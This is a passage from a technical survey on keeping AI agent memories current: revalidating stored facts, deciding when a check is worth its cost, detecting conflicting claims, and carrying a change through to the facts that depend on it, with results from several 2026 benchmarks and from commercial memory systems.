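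| Operation | What the agent does | What the policy layer decides | If the operation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Nominates a fact | Whether to store it, for whom and for how long | Keep it for this session only |
| Retrieve | States what it needs to know | Which records it may see | Continue without the entry, or ask |
| Revalidate | Signals that it needs the current value | How fresh the value must be | Show the stored value only if policy allows, with its source and date |
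| Forget | Requests removal | What to remove, under the retention rules | Retry, then escalate |

The "forget" step has to reach further than the entry itself, because embeddings, summaries and caches may still contain the old date.

Revalidating a record doesn't always require fetching all of it again. A web server can attach a tag to a page that changes whenever the page does, and a browser can send back its stored tag to check whether its copy is current. The server can also specify how long a copy stays fresh. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) points out that the suggestions agents store about how to use a service carry neither kind of information. It proposes that the service mark whether an agent may keep a suggestion and when the suggestion stopped being true.

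Few memory systems require such a check. *Always-On Agents* calls validation "the missing gate" between writing an entry and relying on it. A vector store, for example, makes every entry available as soon as the agent writes it.

### Memories that cite their evidence

Revalidation suits software because the code is both the subject of the memory and the evidence for it. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes how GitHub's coding agents revalidate memories. Each memory contains a fact, the reason it matters and citations to the lines of code that support it. For example, after a developer changes a version number in three files at once, Copilot might store the rule that the three numbers must match, with the location of each.

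When a later session starts, the system puts the most recent memories for that project into the prompt, with instructions to check the lines of code each memory cites before using it. If the code contradicts a memory, the agent stores a corrected version. If the code supports a useful memory, the agent stores it again, which refreshes its date.

GitHub considered a background process that would remove duplicates, resolve conflicts and expire old entries, but judged it too complex and expensive. Agents would still have had to reconcile conflicts when they read the memories, because a project's branches can contain different code. Useful facts are hard to find in a large codebase, but an agent can confirm one with a few file reads. GitHub measured no significant delay from these checks.

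According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot uses only the project facts that pass this check, and deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days. Copilot can learn from proposed changes that developers never merged, because the check filters out facts that the current code doesn't support. In March 2026, GitHub turned Copilot's memory on by default for individual subscribers (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

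The company also tested the agents by planting false memories whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent lines, and it reports that the agents consistently found and corrected them. It doesn't say how many it planted. A citation to a missing line is also easy to catch. It is harder to catch a cited line that is still there but no longer means the same thing because code elsewhere has changed.

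In trials, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on its code reviews was 77% with memory and 75% without. These trials compared checked memories with no memories, so they show that the whole system is useful but not how much the checks contribute.

A citation can also be too broad. A memory that cites a whole file becomes suspect after any edit to that file. *EA-Graph* (2026) instead ties each claim to specific items, such as a configuration key or a lookup table. In its test project of 96 program behaviours, file-level tracking flagged about 88 as suspect after changes that affected only about 17. If the evidence for a claim has changed and the new version isn't available, EA-Graph marks the claim as unprovable.

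### What other companies document

Part of Anthropic's approach in Claude Code is to avoid storing facts that can go stale in this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude's automatic notes leave out anything Claude can work out from the codebase, such as file paths and architecture, and keep things like a user's preferences, deadlines and the location of an issue tracker. Claude Code also records when Claude last wrote each note, and has a command that asks Claude to look for outdated or contradictory instructions and propose edits.

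Anthropic's *Memory tool*, written for developers who build their own agents, is less specific. It suggests prompting Claude to keep its files up to date and deleting files that nobody has opened for a long time. It doesn't describe a check against an outside source, and neither page gives test results.

OpenAI's *Memories* describes the memory of Codex, its coding agent, as a "helpful local recall layer" and advises teams to keep mandatory rules in project documentation. A February 2026 change instructs Codex to weigh the risk that a fact has drifted against the effort of verifying it, according to a description of the change preserved in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of the Codex source code. Codex should check local facts that are easy to verify, and may answer from older memories if it shows where they came from. When it finds an outdated detail, it must correct the memory as well as the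 answer. The description mentions tests on stale facts but gives no figures. *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack* (2026), an outside developer's account, reports that a background process introduced in ChatGPT in June 2026 corrects stale facts as time passes.

Amazon's published material describes two policies. In AWS's *How it works*, the default instructions for factual memories tell the model to add a contradicting fact as a new entry and leave the old one unchanged. *Building smarter AI agents*, an Amazon blog post, says the system prioritizes recent information and marks the outdated memory as invalid. Under both policies, the system compares one memory with another, so it would miss a change that nobody mentioned to the agent.

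LangChain, which makes software for building agents, warns in a ready-made prompt that memory may be outdated or incorrect, and tells the agent to prefer the user's message and verified evidence when they conflict with memory.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking every claim before every action would be slow, so an agent needs a rule for when to check. Let $p$ be the probability that a stored claim is outdated, $L$ the loss from acting on it if it is, and $c$ the cost of checking. The agent should check when

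$$p \times L > c$$

*Sensible Planning*, a 1991 paper on robots, applied the same principle to sensors, proposing that a robot should use one only when the expected benefit of the information outweighs the resources needed to get it.

As an illustration, suppose a regular meeting has a 2% chance of changing rooms on any given day. The probability that it has moved at least once in 30 days is

$$p = 1 - (1 - 0.02)^{30} \approx 0.45$$

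An assistant that stored the room 30 days ago now has to pay a technician $300 to set up video equipment there. It also has to name the room in a reminder, where a mistake would waste about $1 of someone's time. It can ask the organiser, which costs $2 in lost time, or read the calendar, which costs one cent.

| Task | Loss if the room is wrong | Expected loss | Worth asking the organiser? | Worth reading the calendar? |
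|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire the technician | $300 | $136 | Yes | Yes |
| Send the reminder | $1 | $0.45 | No | Yes |

The same entry therefore needs different treatment for different tasks. Asking the organiser becomes worthwhile on the twelfth day if $10 is at stake, but never if only $1 is. The cheap calendar check is worthwhile for both tasks, which helps explain why it is practical for GitHub to check every memory its agents use.

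Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On*, illustrate this with a delivery address that a user gave 60 days ago, which may be good enough for sending routine documents but not for a valuable item. They add that a check doesn't by itself make the address more likely to be right, so it is useful only if some result would change what the agent does.

In their model, an agent can go ahead, check, or decline to act. Declining has its own cost, $\kappa$, such as a late delivery. With a check that is always right, the expected costs are:

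- going ahead: $pL$
- declining: $\kappa$
- checking, then declining if the claim is false: $c + p\kappa$

Checking is better than going ahead when $p(L - \kappa) > c$. The simple rule is the special case $\kappa = 0$, where an agent that finds a claim is false can recover without any loss, for example because the calendar also shows the new room.

If a check can be wrong, higher stakes don't always make it worth doing. Suppose a claim has a 45% chance of being false, checking it costs $2 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and declining to act costs $20. If acting on a false claim would lose up to about $28, the agent should act without checking. Between there and about $196, it should check first. Above that, it should decline without checking, because even if the check confirms the claim, there is still an 8% chance that the claim is false.

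Wang and colleagues built a program called AMV-Guard that applies this reasoning. It identifies which stored claims an action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and picks the checks most likely to affect the decision. They tested it on 640 simulated tasks, three times each. In most tasks, something relevant had changed since the agent stored its memories. Some checks were unreliable, and some claims were impossible to check.

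| Policy | Average cost of checks | Actions allowed | Harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 100% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 1.98 | 62.7% | 28.0% | 74.6% |
| Fixed policy with the same information | 1.84 | 38.8% | 6.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.22 | 44.2% | 7.0% | 73.9% |

An agent can complete a task and still cause harm, so the last two columns can add up to more than 100%. AMV-Guard used 34% fewer resources on checks than the fixed policy and allowed about the same amount of harm. Checking everything used more resources and allowed much more harm, so an agent also has to know when to decline an action. AMV-Guard blocked over half of the proposed actions but let every safe one through.

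These tasks contained far more hidden changes than an ordinary week would, so they exaggerate the harm from never checking. In a simpler version of the test with different software, AMV-Guard's method cut the cost of checks by 21% but blocked a few safe actions and completed slightly fewer tasks.

### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should check also depends on how fast the world changes. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simulated grid where an agent scored points by reaching holes before they disappeared. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsidered at every opportunity. Reconsidering took time that the agent could have spent moving.

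When the grid changed slowly, bold agents scored better because cautious ones wasted time confirming plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared. These agents were rechecking plans, but the same trade-off applies to rechecking stored facts. An agent that rechecked every memory at the same interval would check meeting rooms too rarely or home addresses too often.

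### Agents that check the wrong memories

The cost-of-checking rule assumes that an agent can tell which of its memories most need a check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether language models can. Each model had to choose a business response to a competitor's price cut. It had six one-line memories and could look up the original records behind two of them. One memory was a warning that a certain discount had hurt customer retention and that the company must not use it again. A newer record had withdrawn that warning, and any model that looked up the memory's source would see this.

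Six recent Claude and GPT models could each check two memories. They checked the one containing a warning in only 20% of cases, less often than if they had picked two memories at random. When the warning was out of date, they followed it in 77% of cases. When the memory contained neutral details instead of a warning, they checked it 67% of the time. The models apparently treated the warning as settled and used their checks on other memories.

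Nakayashiki then reserved one of the two lookups for checking the outdated warning. Decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten other models, mostly from other companies, improved from 92 to 247 out of 250. In other settings, models can still follow a memory over an authoritative source, but the main problem here was that they hadn't looked it up.

Showing the models the date of each latest record didn't measurably help. Adding a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that set a limit on a possible action did, raising correct decisions in a similar test from 16 out of 150 to all 150. The instruction suited that test because the outdated memory limited the most tempting action. It could fail with other kinds of outdated memory. Allowing four checks instead of two also helped, and the models then looked up the warning in 89% of cases.

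### Claims with no outside record

Revalidation is least useful for a person's preferences, because only the user can confirm them, and asking means interrupting the user. No database shows whether someone still prefers morning meetings, for example. GitHub's Copilot checks facts about code against the code, but "uses its best judgment" on whether a user's preference still applies.

That makes checking more burdensome, but the rule is still useful. An agent that orders lunch can assume that someone still likes sparkling water, since a mistake hardly matters, but it should ask before assuming that they no longer have a peanut allergy. For cases in between, it can state the assumption where the user will see it, for example by writing "I've asked for a morning slot, as usual" in the confirmation.

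Outside records can be wrong too. If the organiser announced the new room by email but forgot to edit the calendar, an assistant that trusts the calendar will replace a correct memory with an outdated one. Developers therefore have to decide which source the agent should trust for each kind of fact. Even a correct answer can become outdated between the check and the action, so an agent that checks the room on Monday for a Thursday delivery may need to check again before delivering the projector.

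Remembering a single fact is often pointless when the agent can easily look it up, as it can with the room in the calendar. This is why Claude Code's notes leave out file paths. But an agent without memory would have to discover where every fact is recorded each time. Copilot's note about the three version numbers saves it from searching the whole project, and it only has to read three lines to confirm that the note still applies.

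## Can a system tell that two stored claims conflict?

An agent has to notice a conflict before it can settle it. If it resolves conflicts at write time, it has to find the stored entry for Room A when the entry for Room B arrives. If it resolves them at read time, it has to recognise that two retrieved entries answer the same question. An agent that keeps conflicts open has to know which facts are in dispute, and even one that checks the room calendar has to find the entries that the calendar contradicts. Only a system that stores every claim without checking it can do without detection.

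To detect a conflict, a system must decide whether two entries are about the same fact, even if they are worded differently, and if so, whether both can be true. "The meeting is in Room A" and "the meeting is on the first floor" are both about where the meeting is, but they don't conflict if Room A is on that floor.

### Five ways to look for a conflict

The method that needs the least computation is a similarity threshold. The system treats two entries as about the same fact when the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a set value. Suppose the store contains "The planning meeting is in Room A". The message "Planning's been bumped to B" may score below the threshold, and the system would then miss the conflict. "The budget meeting is in Room A" differs from the stored sentence by one word and may score above the threshold, and the system would then overwrite an entry about a different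 meeting.

Similar wording shows only that two entries share a topic, so *MEMOIR* (2026) adds further checks. A pair goes to a language model only if its similarity is at least 0.85 and it triggers a word-based contradiction detector. The model assesses the pair under three prompts, one of which tests whether the entries might be compatible, and the system retires the older entry if at least two of the three results favour doing so. These checks should reduce false alarms, but the message about planning and B would probably never reach the language model.

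*SuperLocalMemory V3* (2026) computes a contradiction score from the embeddings and marks the older entry as superseded when the score exceeds 0.45. Its example is an agent that stores "the API uses REST" in one project and "the API uses GraphQL" in another. If the projects have separate APIs, both statements are true, and marking either one as superseded leaves the agent wrong about that project.

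Name matching looks for known names in the text. A system with "planning meeting" on its list links any two entries that contain those words. It misses a later entry that calls the meeting "the Thursday session". It also links "the planning meeting starts at ten" to the entry about Room A unless something else separates times from places. Short names cause more false links. When Murshed matched names as bare strings, forms such as "John" and "Democratic" linked 42% of 6,083 unrelated statements to facts in the test. Matching only at word boundaries cut that to 2.5%.

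Entity resolution works out which names refer to the same thing, a problem that database researchers have studied since the 1960s. One simple method compares three-letter sequences. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of such sequences in two names, their similarity is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"Marcelo Ebrard", the name of a Mexican politician, contains 12 three-letter sequences, counting the space as a letter. "Ebrard" contains four, all of which also appear in the full name, so the similarity is 4/12, or 0.33. The nickname "VR46" shares no sequence with "Valentino Rossi", the motorcycle racer it refers to, so only a table of aliases can connect them. Any method that links surnames to full names may also confuse two people called Harris.

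A language model can compare the entries directly. *CIG* (2026), a method for measuring how much a discussion adds to what has already been said, retrieves stored claims similar to each new one. A model then judges whether either claim implies or contradicts the other, and if they contradict, the new claim replaces the old one. *PreCoMem* (2026) also has the model judge whether the new message corrects a mistake or reports a change. But because the system has scored the message as surprising, the prompt begins by stating that it strongly contradicts existing memories. A surprising message may not contradict anything, and this opening may push the model to find a conflict.

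What counts as a conflict isn't always clear. In one case from *SubtleMemory* (2026), a benchmark on distinguishing related memories, one session describes the novel *The Fault in Our Stars* as young adult and another describes it as realistic fiction. The expected answer is that the sessions conflict and the type of book is unresolved. Mem0, running with GPT-5.4, reported both descriptions instead. Its answer seems better than the expected one, because "young adult" describes the book's readers and "realistic fiction" describes its content.

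Comparing a new claim with everything in the store would take too many model calls, so systems usually compare it only with its nearest neighbours. This is one reason MOSAIC, the system built by Zhao and colleagues, missed 17 of the 50 errors planted in clinical guidelines. About 60% of the misses were logical contradictions between entries too far apart for the search to pair. In the rest, the model accepted a wrong number because it looked plausible.

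Six other memory systems found between one and seven of the 50 errors. They ran on GPT-4o, while MOSAIC ran on a newer model, Qwen3.5-Plus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of checking claims when they are stored. The comparison also counted only planted errors, so it doesn't show how often MOSAIC flags correct guidance.

Rules over structured fields avoid some of this guesswork. If the store has a field for each meeting's room, a program can report a conflict whenever two entries give it different values. But the extractor must use the same field both times. If it writes "room: A" on Monday and "venue: B" on Wednesday, the rule misses the conflict. The rule also reports a false conflict when a meeting takes place in two rooms joined by video.

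### Facts that changed, with full names and short ones

Murshed's StaleBench also measures how well several of these methods work. Each of its 892 changing facts, such as a person's team, employer or political party, had only one value in each year. Wikidata's dates determine which value is current, so the answer doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Murshed tuned the methods on 424 facts and tested them on the other 468, which produced 995 statements.

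When a system judged that a new statement was about a fact already in the store, it overwrote the old statement. Murshed then counted how often the top search result gave a fact's current value. In one version of the test, every statement used the subject's full name. In the other, the first statement used the full name and later ones used a short form, such as "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard", wherever the name allowed it.

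| How the system recognises the same fact | Full names | Short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact name matching | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Shared letter sequences | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Table of aliases | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Language model (GLM-4.6) | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Perfect same-fact detection | 97.9% | 82.7% |
| Shared letter sequences, used on the question too | 98.9% | 83.1% |
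| Table of aliases, used on the question too | 99.4% | 91.2% |

Exact matching does about as well as perfect detection when statements use full names. When they use short forms, it can't link the later statements to the first, and it scattered 89% of the facts over several entries. Perfect detection also loses 15 points, because the latest statement about Ebrard may lack his first name. Perfect detection correctly keeps only that statement, so a similarity search for "Marcelo Ebrard" can miss it.

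That search problem takes little compute to fix. Memory systems typically resolve names when they store a claim, but search by similarity alone when they answer a question. Murshed ran the same name matcher on the question, retrieved the entries filed under the matching name and put the newest first. This raised the score for letter sequences from 71.4% to 83.1% without any model calls, and the score for the alias table from 77.6% to 91.2%.

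These gains depend on favourable conditions. Every question gave the subject's full name, whereas a person might ask "who does he play for now?" The matchers also had a list of only the subjects in the questions. When Murshed extended that list to 2,995 names, the gap between matching by letter sequences and perfect detection grew from 11 points to 29 with ordinary search.

Letter sequences did even worse on real nicknames. Murshed collected nicknames and misspellings from Wikidata and Wikipedia, and kept the mechanical short forms for subjects who had none. Using letter sequences on both statements and questions then gave 67.9%, compared with 95.9% for a complete table of aliases.

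A detector can split one fact across several entries, which leaves an outdated version in the store, or merge different facts into one entry, which can overwrite a true claim. With short forms, the similarity threshold split 55% of the facts and created 98 entries that mixed different facts. The alias table split 7% and created 25 mixed entries.

The language model did worse than the similarity threshold in both versions. For each new statement, it was given the four most similar stored ones and had to identify which, if any, was about the same fact. When the store contained an earlier version of the fact, the four included it 97% of the time with full names and 86% with short forms. So the model usually had the right candidate but wrongly treated it as a separate fact. Murshed tried only one model, which is now old, with one prompt and no list of names. A current model with such a list might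 do much better, but nobody has run that test on StaleBench.

The 468 test facts also involve 467 different subjects, so a system that recognises the name has nearly always found the fact. A personal assistant, by contrast, may have hundreds of entries about one user, and knowing that two of them concern that user hardly helps it tell whether they are about the same fact. The 97% for exact name matching is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work in a personal memory.

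### Running the same test on working systems

Murshed also tested three memory systems that developers use, along with a reconstruction of ERASE. This audit covered only 150 facts and 329 statements. Each system used Qwen2.5-14B, a small model, or the larger GLM-4.6 to manage its memory. In every case, Qwen2.5-14B then answered the questions from the five top results, without seeing any dates. These are the results with full names:

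| System | Top result gives only the current value | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search, no detection | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Mem0, earlier release | 57.3% | 72.0% |
| Mem0, later release | 48.0% | 62.7% |
| Graphiti, default search | 34.7% | 59.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| LangMem, small model | 77.3% | 83.3% |
| LangMem, larger model | 14.7% | 61.3% |
| ERASE, small model | 86.0% | 86.7% |
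| ERASE, larger model | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| Perfect same-fact detection | 98.7% | 100% |

Mem0's earlier release (0.1.118) made 149 updates and 31 deletions. The later, add-only release (2.0.11) made 857 additions and no updates. A developer relying on descriptions of the older system would expect a check that no longer runs.

Even the earlier release often failed to carry out its decisions. An update could give an old memory the new statement's label but leave the old text in place. The release returned the current value first on 91.3% of questions when judged by the memories' labels, but on only 57.3% when judged by their text.

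A detector also can't compare claims that the extractor didn't store. When Murshed ran the earlier release with GLM-4.6, the model took Mem0's instruction to extract facts about the user literally and ignored 307 of the 329 statements because they were about other people.

Graphiti detected most changes, marking 157 facts as invalid in data that contained 179 changes. But its default search doesn't use these marks, and it ranked an invalid fact above a valid one on 96 of the 150 questions. Putting valid facts first raised its score from 34.7% to 83.3%. Graphiti has a filter for this, but developers have to switch it on.

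With the small model, LangChain's memory library, LangMem, updated individual statements, but with the larger model it combined them into career histories that list every team with its years. As a result, the larger model's top result named both a current and an outdated value on 72% of questions. About a quarter of the top results mentioned years after 2020, when the data ends, so the model had evidently added facts from its training.

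ERASE has a model keep, rewrite or delete the five stored facts nearest to each new statement. The small model sometimes deleted facts about people not mentioned in the new statement, and on 13% of questions no version of the fact was left in the results. With the larger model this happened on only 1%, and ERASE had the best scores of the four systems. With short forms of names, however, its share of correct answers fell from 98.0% to 81.3%. A statement about "Ebrard" often failed to retrieve the older entry under his full name, so the model couldn't edit it.

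The audit can't reliably rank these products because it used so few facts and only one model to answer the questions. It does give developers a reason to test the exact release and model they plan to use. The problems can also be easy to fix. When Murshed matched the name in each question and kept only the newest entry for that name, correct answers with Mem0's later release rose from 62.7% to 99.3%. This data favors that fix, because the newest statement is always the current one.

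### Six systems and three kinds of conflict

MemConflict, the benchmark by Tao and colleagues, tests whether a system can tell a change from a mistake or from two claims that hold under different conditions. StaleBench doesn't test this because every fact in it really changed. MemConflict contains the chat histories of 12 simulated users, with an average of 52 sessions, about 204,000 tokens and 124 questions per user.

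Some questions are about real changes, such as a new job. Others are about facts that can't change, such as a birthplace, after a later session has given a false value. For conditional preferences, the question is when a named preference applies, for example when the user prefers coffee. Tao and colleagues separately asked whether the history contained contradictory values.

| System | Real change | False contradiction | Condition | Noticed the contradiction |
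|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36.0% | 26.4% | 71.2% | 25.0% |
| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 20.8% |
| Letta | 39.6% | 22.2% | 84.4% | 20.3% |
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% | 84.5% | 23.6% |
| Mem0 | 12.2% | 19.4% | 76.7% | 15.3% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% | 24.3% | 6.9% |

No system detected more than a quarter of the contradictions. Memobase gave the right value in 42% of these cases but detected the contradiction in only 7%. When it answered correctly without detecting the contradiction, it may have ranked the true statement first by luck or never stored the false one.

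LangMem did best on questions about changes and worst on those about conditions, perhaps because a system that readily updates its entries also drops the conditions attached to them. Its top three results included the entry with the right answer for 78% of the questions about changes, but LangMem answered only 50% of them correctly. For most other systems, more of the errors came from failing to retrieve the right entry.

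Every system did worse when more sessions separated the two claims, when the history contained more unrelated conversation, and when it included similar facts about other people. Removing the facts about other people raised every system's score, but large differences between systems remained.

The questions about false contradictions are somewhat unfair. A birthplace can't change, so a careful system could tell that one of the two claims is wrong, but the benchmark treats the earlier one as true. A system that said the birthplace was in dispute would score zero on accuracy.

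### Conflicts that disappear between agents

A system also can't detect a conflict unless a model sees both claims, and dividing work among agents makes that less likely. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 legal review tasks, for instance by changing a figure in some folders but not others. The agents had to write a report on anything worrying in the documents, and they weren't told about the planted conflicts.

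In one arrangement, a single agent did all the work. In another, a lead agent could hand parts of it to worker agents. In the third, the lead had to delegate all the reading. Each worker read a different set of documents, and the lead saw only what the workers reported. Three models ran every task twice under each arrangement, with about the same budget.

| Arrangement | Agents read both claims | Lead agent had both claims | Report flagged the conflict |
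|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Delegation optional | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Delegation required | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, the agents found more of the evidence but flagged fewer conflicts. Between them, the agents read both claims in 301 cases, but the workers' reports included both in only 106 of those. A worker that reads that revenue was $40 million has no reason to mention it if the figure looks ordinary and the contradictory figure is in another worker's folder.

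Required delegation caught more conflicts than a single agent on the same cases when one worker had read both claims (34.2% against 22.5%), but fewer when the claims had gone to different workers (10.0% against 18.9%). Even when both claims reached the lead, it flagged only 17.1% of the conflicts if the claims came from separate sources, compared with 72.2% if one source had supplied both. Some of that difference may be because a worker who supplied both claims had already pointed out the discrepancy.

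The tests used documents rather than long-term memories, and all the conflicts were numerical. Required delegation also changed several things at once, since it split up the documents and stopped the lead from reading them. Optional delegation did best for all three models, so the results count against strict partitions, not against using several agents. In a shared memory, the equivalent precaution would be to let at least one agent read the original entries on a topic instead of relying on summaries.

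### Looking inside the store

Most tests of agent memory grade answers to questions, and a wrong answer doesn't always show whether the fault was in detection, search or the model that reads the search results. In *Beyond Downstream QA*, Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026) inspected the memory store after adding each document. They wrote 30 histories of changing facts and had language models turn them into 147 emails, meeting notes and other documents. In one history, a customer runs a PostgreSQL database, evaluates two replacements, chooses one called Aurora and starts migrating to it.

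The system they tested, which they don't name, works much like Mem0's 2025 design, except that its model chooses between creating a new fact and confirming, updating or superseding an existing one. Over 11 runs, it chose the right operation 20.1% of the time. Accuracy was 34% when the documents stated the facts almost word for word, and 10% when the system had to infer them from longer texts.

The store was in better condition than that figure suggests, because a wrong operation can still leave the right information in place. When a document required a change, the system changed something 73.6% of the time. It also changed facts in 22.2% of cases where the document merely confirmed them. It accumulated about 22 facts on the hardest histories, compared with 10 on the easiest, partly because it created new entries instead of updating old ones.

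The system's answers were a poor guide to what its store contained. On average, the store contained 60.6% of the claims it should have, and the system answered 48.8% of questions correctly. In about a fifth of the histories, the system would have passed on one measure and failed on the other. Sometimes the store was right but the search didn't find the fact, and sometimes the model pieced together a correct answer from a faulty store. Toma and colleagues tested four variants of the system and got similar results, but all four share the same basic design. Language models also wrote most of the documents and helped to grade the results.

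### What would settle the question

None of these tests uses ordinary conversations between people and their assistants. StaleBench builds its sentences from templates, MemConflict simulates its users, and the other tests rely on planted or generated conflicts. Tao and colleagues call for data from natural long-term interactions. The best evidence would come from months of real conversations, shared with the users' consent and then labeled by several people, who would mark which claims conflict and which only seem to. Their disagreements would also be worth reporting, since some cases will resemble the dispute over *The Fault in Our Stars*.

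Such a test should measure false alarms as carefully as misses, because real conflicts may be rare. Suppose 100 documents discuss known facts, and 10 of them change a fact while 90 confirm one. At the rates Toma and colleagues measured, a memory system would make about 7 justified changes and 20 unjustified ones. A benchmark containing only conflicts would record only the 7 justified changes.

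## Can a change be carried through to the claims that depend on it?

A user tells her assistant that she has moved from Eastfield to Westfield, and the assistant replaces her old address. But its memory may still list her commute as 20 minutes, along with her gym and nearest pharmacy, all stored while she lived in Eastfield. Her message didn't mention any of these. If she later asks where to collect a prescription, the assistant may send her to the pharmacy near her old address.

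A change to one fact can make another outdated. For example, when a user's address changes, their saved pharmacy may no longer be the right one. Methods that only compare entries about the same fact can't detect these propagated conflicts, because an address and a pharmacy are different facts. The agent needs either an earlier record of which entries depend on the address or a model that can infer those dependencies.

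### Recording the reasons for each belief

AI researchers met this problem in the 1970s. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990), a review of the subject, traces the standard solution to Jon Doyle's master's thesis at MIT, which described a separate module that maintains beliefs for a reasoning program. Doyle called the module a truth maintenance system and published a full account in 1979. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) explains that the module records the justifications for each belief and uses them to update the whole set of beliefs when a hypothesis fails.

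A justification has the form

$$\langle I \mid O \rightarrow c \rangle$$

which means that the program believes $c$ if it believes everything in the list $I$ and nothing in the list $O$. A belief can have several justifications and needs only one that works. The assistant's four entries might look like this:

| Entry | Requires | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|
| $h$: she lives in Eastfield | Her message in January | $m$: she has moved |
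| $c$: her commute takes 20 minutes | $h$ and the location of her office | Nothing |
| $p$: the nearest pharmacy is Bell's | $h$ | Nothing |
| $g$: she uses the gym on Mill Road | Either $h$, because it is close, or $e$: her employer pays for it | Nothing |

When she reports the move, the system adds $m$ and does the following:

1. It withdraws $h$, whose only justification no longer works.
2. It provisionally withdraws everything that relied on $h$, which means $c$, $p$ and $g$.
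3. It looks for another justification for each. Her employer still pays for the gym, so $g$ returns. The commute and the pharmacy stay out.

AGM's requirements would have let the assistant keep its belief about the pharmacy after giving up the address. Doyle's system drops that belief because it has no other recorded support. The system also keeps the withdrawn entries with their justifications, so it can restore $h$, $c$ and $p$ if the report of a move turns out to be a mistake. It doesn't accept circular support. If the only evidence that she uses the gym is her membership, and the only evidence of a membership is that she uses the gym, the system drops both beliefs. The reasoning program has to find the new commute time.

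Doyle's system works with one set of beliefs at a time, which is awkward when two sources disagree about whether she has moved. De Kleer (1986), in *An assumption-based TMS*, presents a version that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Let $E$ be the assumption that she lives in Eastfield, $W$ that she lives in Westfield, and $S$ that her employer still pays for the gym:

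| Belief | Holds under |
|---|---|
| Her commute takes 20 minutes | $\{E\}$ |
| Her commute takes 45 minutes | $\{W\}$ |
| The nearest pharmacy is Bell's | $\{E\}$ |
| She uses the gym on Mill Road | $\{E\}$ or $\{S\}$ |

She lives in only one place, so the system rejects any set of assumptions that contains both $E$ and $W$. It can still report a commute of 20 or 45 minutes depending on her address, and it can switch between the two without retracting anything. This suits an agent that leaves a conflict unresolved. But $n$ assumptions have $2^n$ subsets, so the labels can grow very long.

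Both versions depend on a reasoning program that reports the premises of every conclusion it draws. A language model normally doesn't report its premises when it writes a conclusion such as "the nearest pharmacy is Bell's" into a memory.

### How often memory systems carry a change through

*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 100 simulated histories, half about someone's personal life and half about a software project. Each history contains about 35,000 tokens of conversation, most of it filler. Two hand-made graphs specify which facts in the conversations depend on which others.

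Two of the benchmark's six tasks test dependencies. In Cascade, the user states a rule in advance, for example that a diagnosis of high blood pressure would mean switching to a drug called Thrynexol. The user later reports the diagnosis, and the system must name the new drug. In Absence, a fact changes but no rule supplies new values for the facts that depend on it, so the right answer is that those values are uncertain. A system gets credit only if it also answered correctly before the change, because otherwise it could pass Absence by never storing the dependent fact.

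All six systems ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model:

| System | Exact recall of a stored fact | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Embedding search | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 67% | 3% | 0% |
| Graphiti | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| One text file that the model edits | 94% | 5% | 6% |
| A wiki that the model compiles | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Average | 62% | 3% | 2% |

Jung and colleagues originally reported averages of 2.9% and 1.4%. They later removed ten Absence questions whose conversations did state the new value.

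The systems did just as badly when only one step separated the two facts, so longer chains of dependencies don't explain the low scores. Most of the systems had stored both the rule and the change. In one case that Jung and colleagues traced, Graphiti's search returned the rule and the old value but not the change. Embedding search and Mem0 did return the change, but the model still gave the old value. *MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark on facts that no single record states, also attributes most failures to retrieval, because a system can return an intermediate fact when asked for it directly but doesn't fetch it for the question that needs it.

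### What Jung and colleagues tried

They then changed one part of the setup at a time, mostly on subsets of 10 to 40 histories.

| Change | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically optimised prompts | Near zero | Near zero |
| Retrieving up to 40 items instead of 5 | 0–2% | 2–24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 writes the answers | 1–5% | 0–12% |
| No filler in the history | At most 14% | At most 14% |
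| Instructions to find the rule and check for a change | 0–34% | 0–42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 maintains the text file | 32% | 60% |

The step-by-step instructions helped most with embedding search, where the model already had the evidence. But they give the model a method for solving the problem being tested, and they lowered exact recall with embedding search from 95% to 55%.

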